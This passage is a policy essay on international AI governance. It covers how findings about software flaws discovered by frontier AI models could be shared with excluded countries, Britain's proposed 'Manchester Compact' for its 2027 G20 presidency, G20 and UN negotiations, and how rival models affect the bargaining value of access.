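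If a developer won't share a model with a country, the model's users can still share the flaws they find. Ilves argues that European institutions can't help operators close a gap without knowing which flaws the models are discovering. But sending full details to hundreds of agencies before a repair exists would make a leak much more likely. Most operators need only the product's name, the flaw's severity and the repair date, which would be enough for a power company to plan a shutdown. Sharing findings won't help protect a country's own software if nobody has examined it.

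Governments have begun to pay for some of this. Britain's latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office. On 7 July the EU published an action plan with nine measures, including access to frontier systems, but no new legislation (The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*). Euronews described the plan as mostly recommendations, plus an attempt to negotiate early access with American companies.

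### The Manchester Compact and other talks

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, for 2027, and Burnham wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He announced four aims on 30 November:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
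- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of them promises foreign defenders access to a model. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports that Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that common standards should secure "transparency and access" (translated), but that could mean access for government testers. Incident reports and independent checks would still help excluded countries, which now learn of dangers mainly from the developers.

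The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), summarising a Politico analysis, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and divisions within the British government among the obstacles.

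The G20 normally acts by consensus, so one unwilling member can block or dilute a text. In September all its members backed an American accord that favors existing regulators over new ones (TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026)). Other efforts are at an early stage. All 193 UN members could take part in a dialogue in Geneva in July, and the next session is in May 2027 (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN, hoping that the US midterm elections have weakened Trump's resistance. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

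### Does unequal access help or hinder agreement?

Excluded countries have reason to resent the terms on which others got access. Days before the September accord, an account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI and singled out Anthropic, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). China backed the accord anyway. Resentment may matter more when an agreement has stricter requirements, such as opening a country's own laboratories to inspection.

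Rival models are probably a greater obstacle. Suppose a country would gain 100 from access to an American model and lose 50 from the safety commitments the United States asks for in return. The country should agree. But if it could gain 60 by downloading a Chinese model instead, American access would add only 40, so it should refuse. Access is therefore most useful as an inducement while few substitutes exist, which gives the United States a reason to bargain early.

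Countries that host no AI developers have the most to gain from common standards but the least power to insist on them, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. Acting together would help, but each country has an incentive to seek its own place in an access programme first. Once it has access, it may be reluctant to risk losing it by criticising the supplier.

Countries still share an interest in defence, because they run much of the same software and attackers use poorly protected devices in one country to strike another. Even the United States gains when foreign routers are repaired. Countries should find it easier to agree to exchange findings than to exchange models, because the sender keeps its advantage. But China's rules restrict what researchers may tell foreign organisations about unrepaired flaws, and intelligence services everywhere have reasons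 to keep some flaws secret.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also urged the G7 to form a US-led AI coalition, and Canada supported the idea. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* warned that the US government's willingness to act alone could undermine it. Giving members early notice of restrictions would address part of that concern.

Diplomacy also moves more slowly than AI development. Britain's presidency lasts a year, while Anthropic estimates that Mythos Preview was ahead of open models for a little over four months. An agreement to share one named model could be out of date before governments signed it. A standing rule, such as a minimum notice period or a reserved place for each country's response team, would also cover later models.
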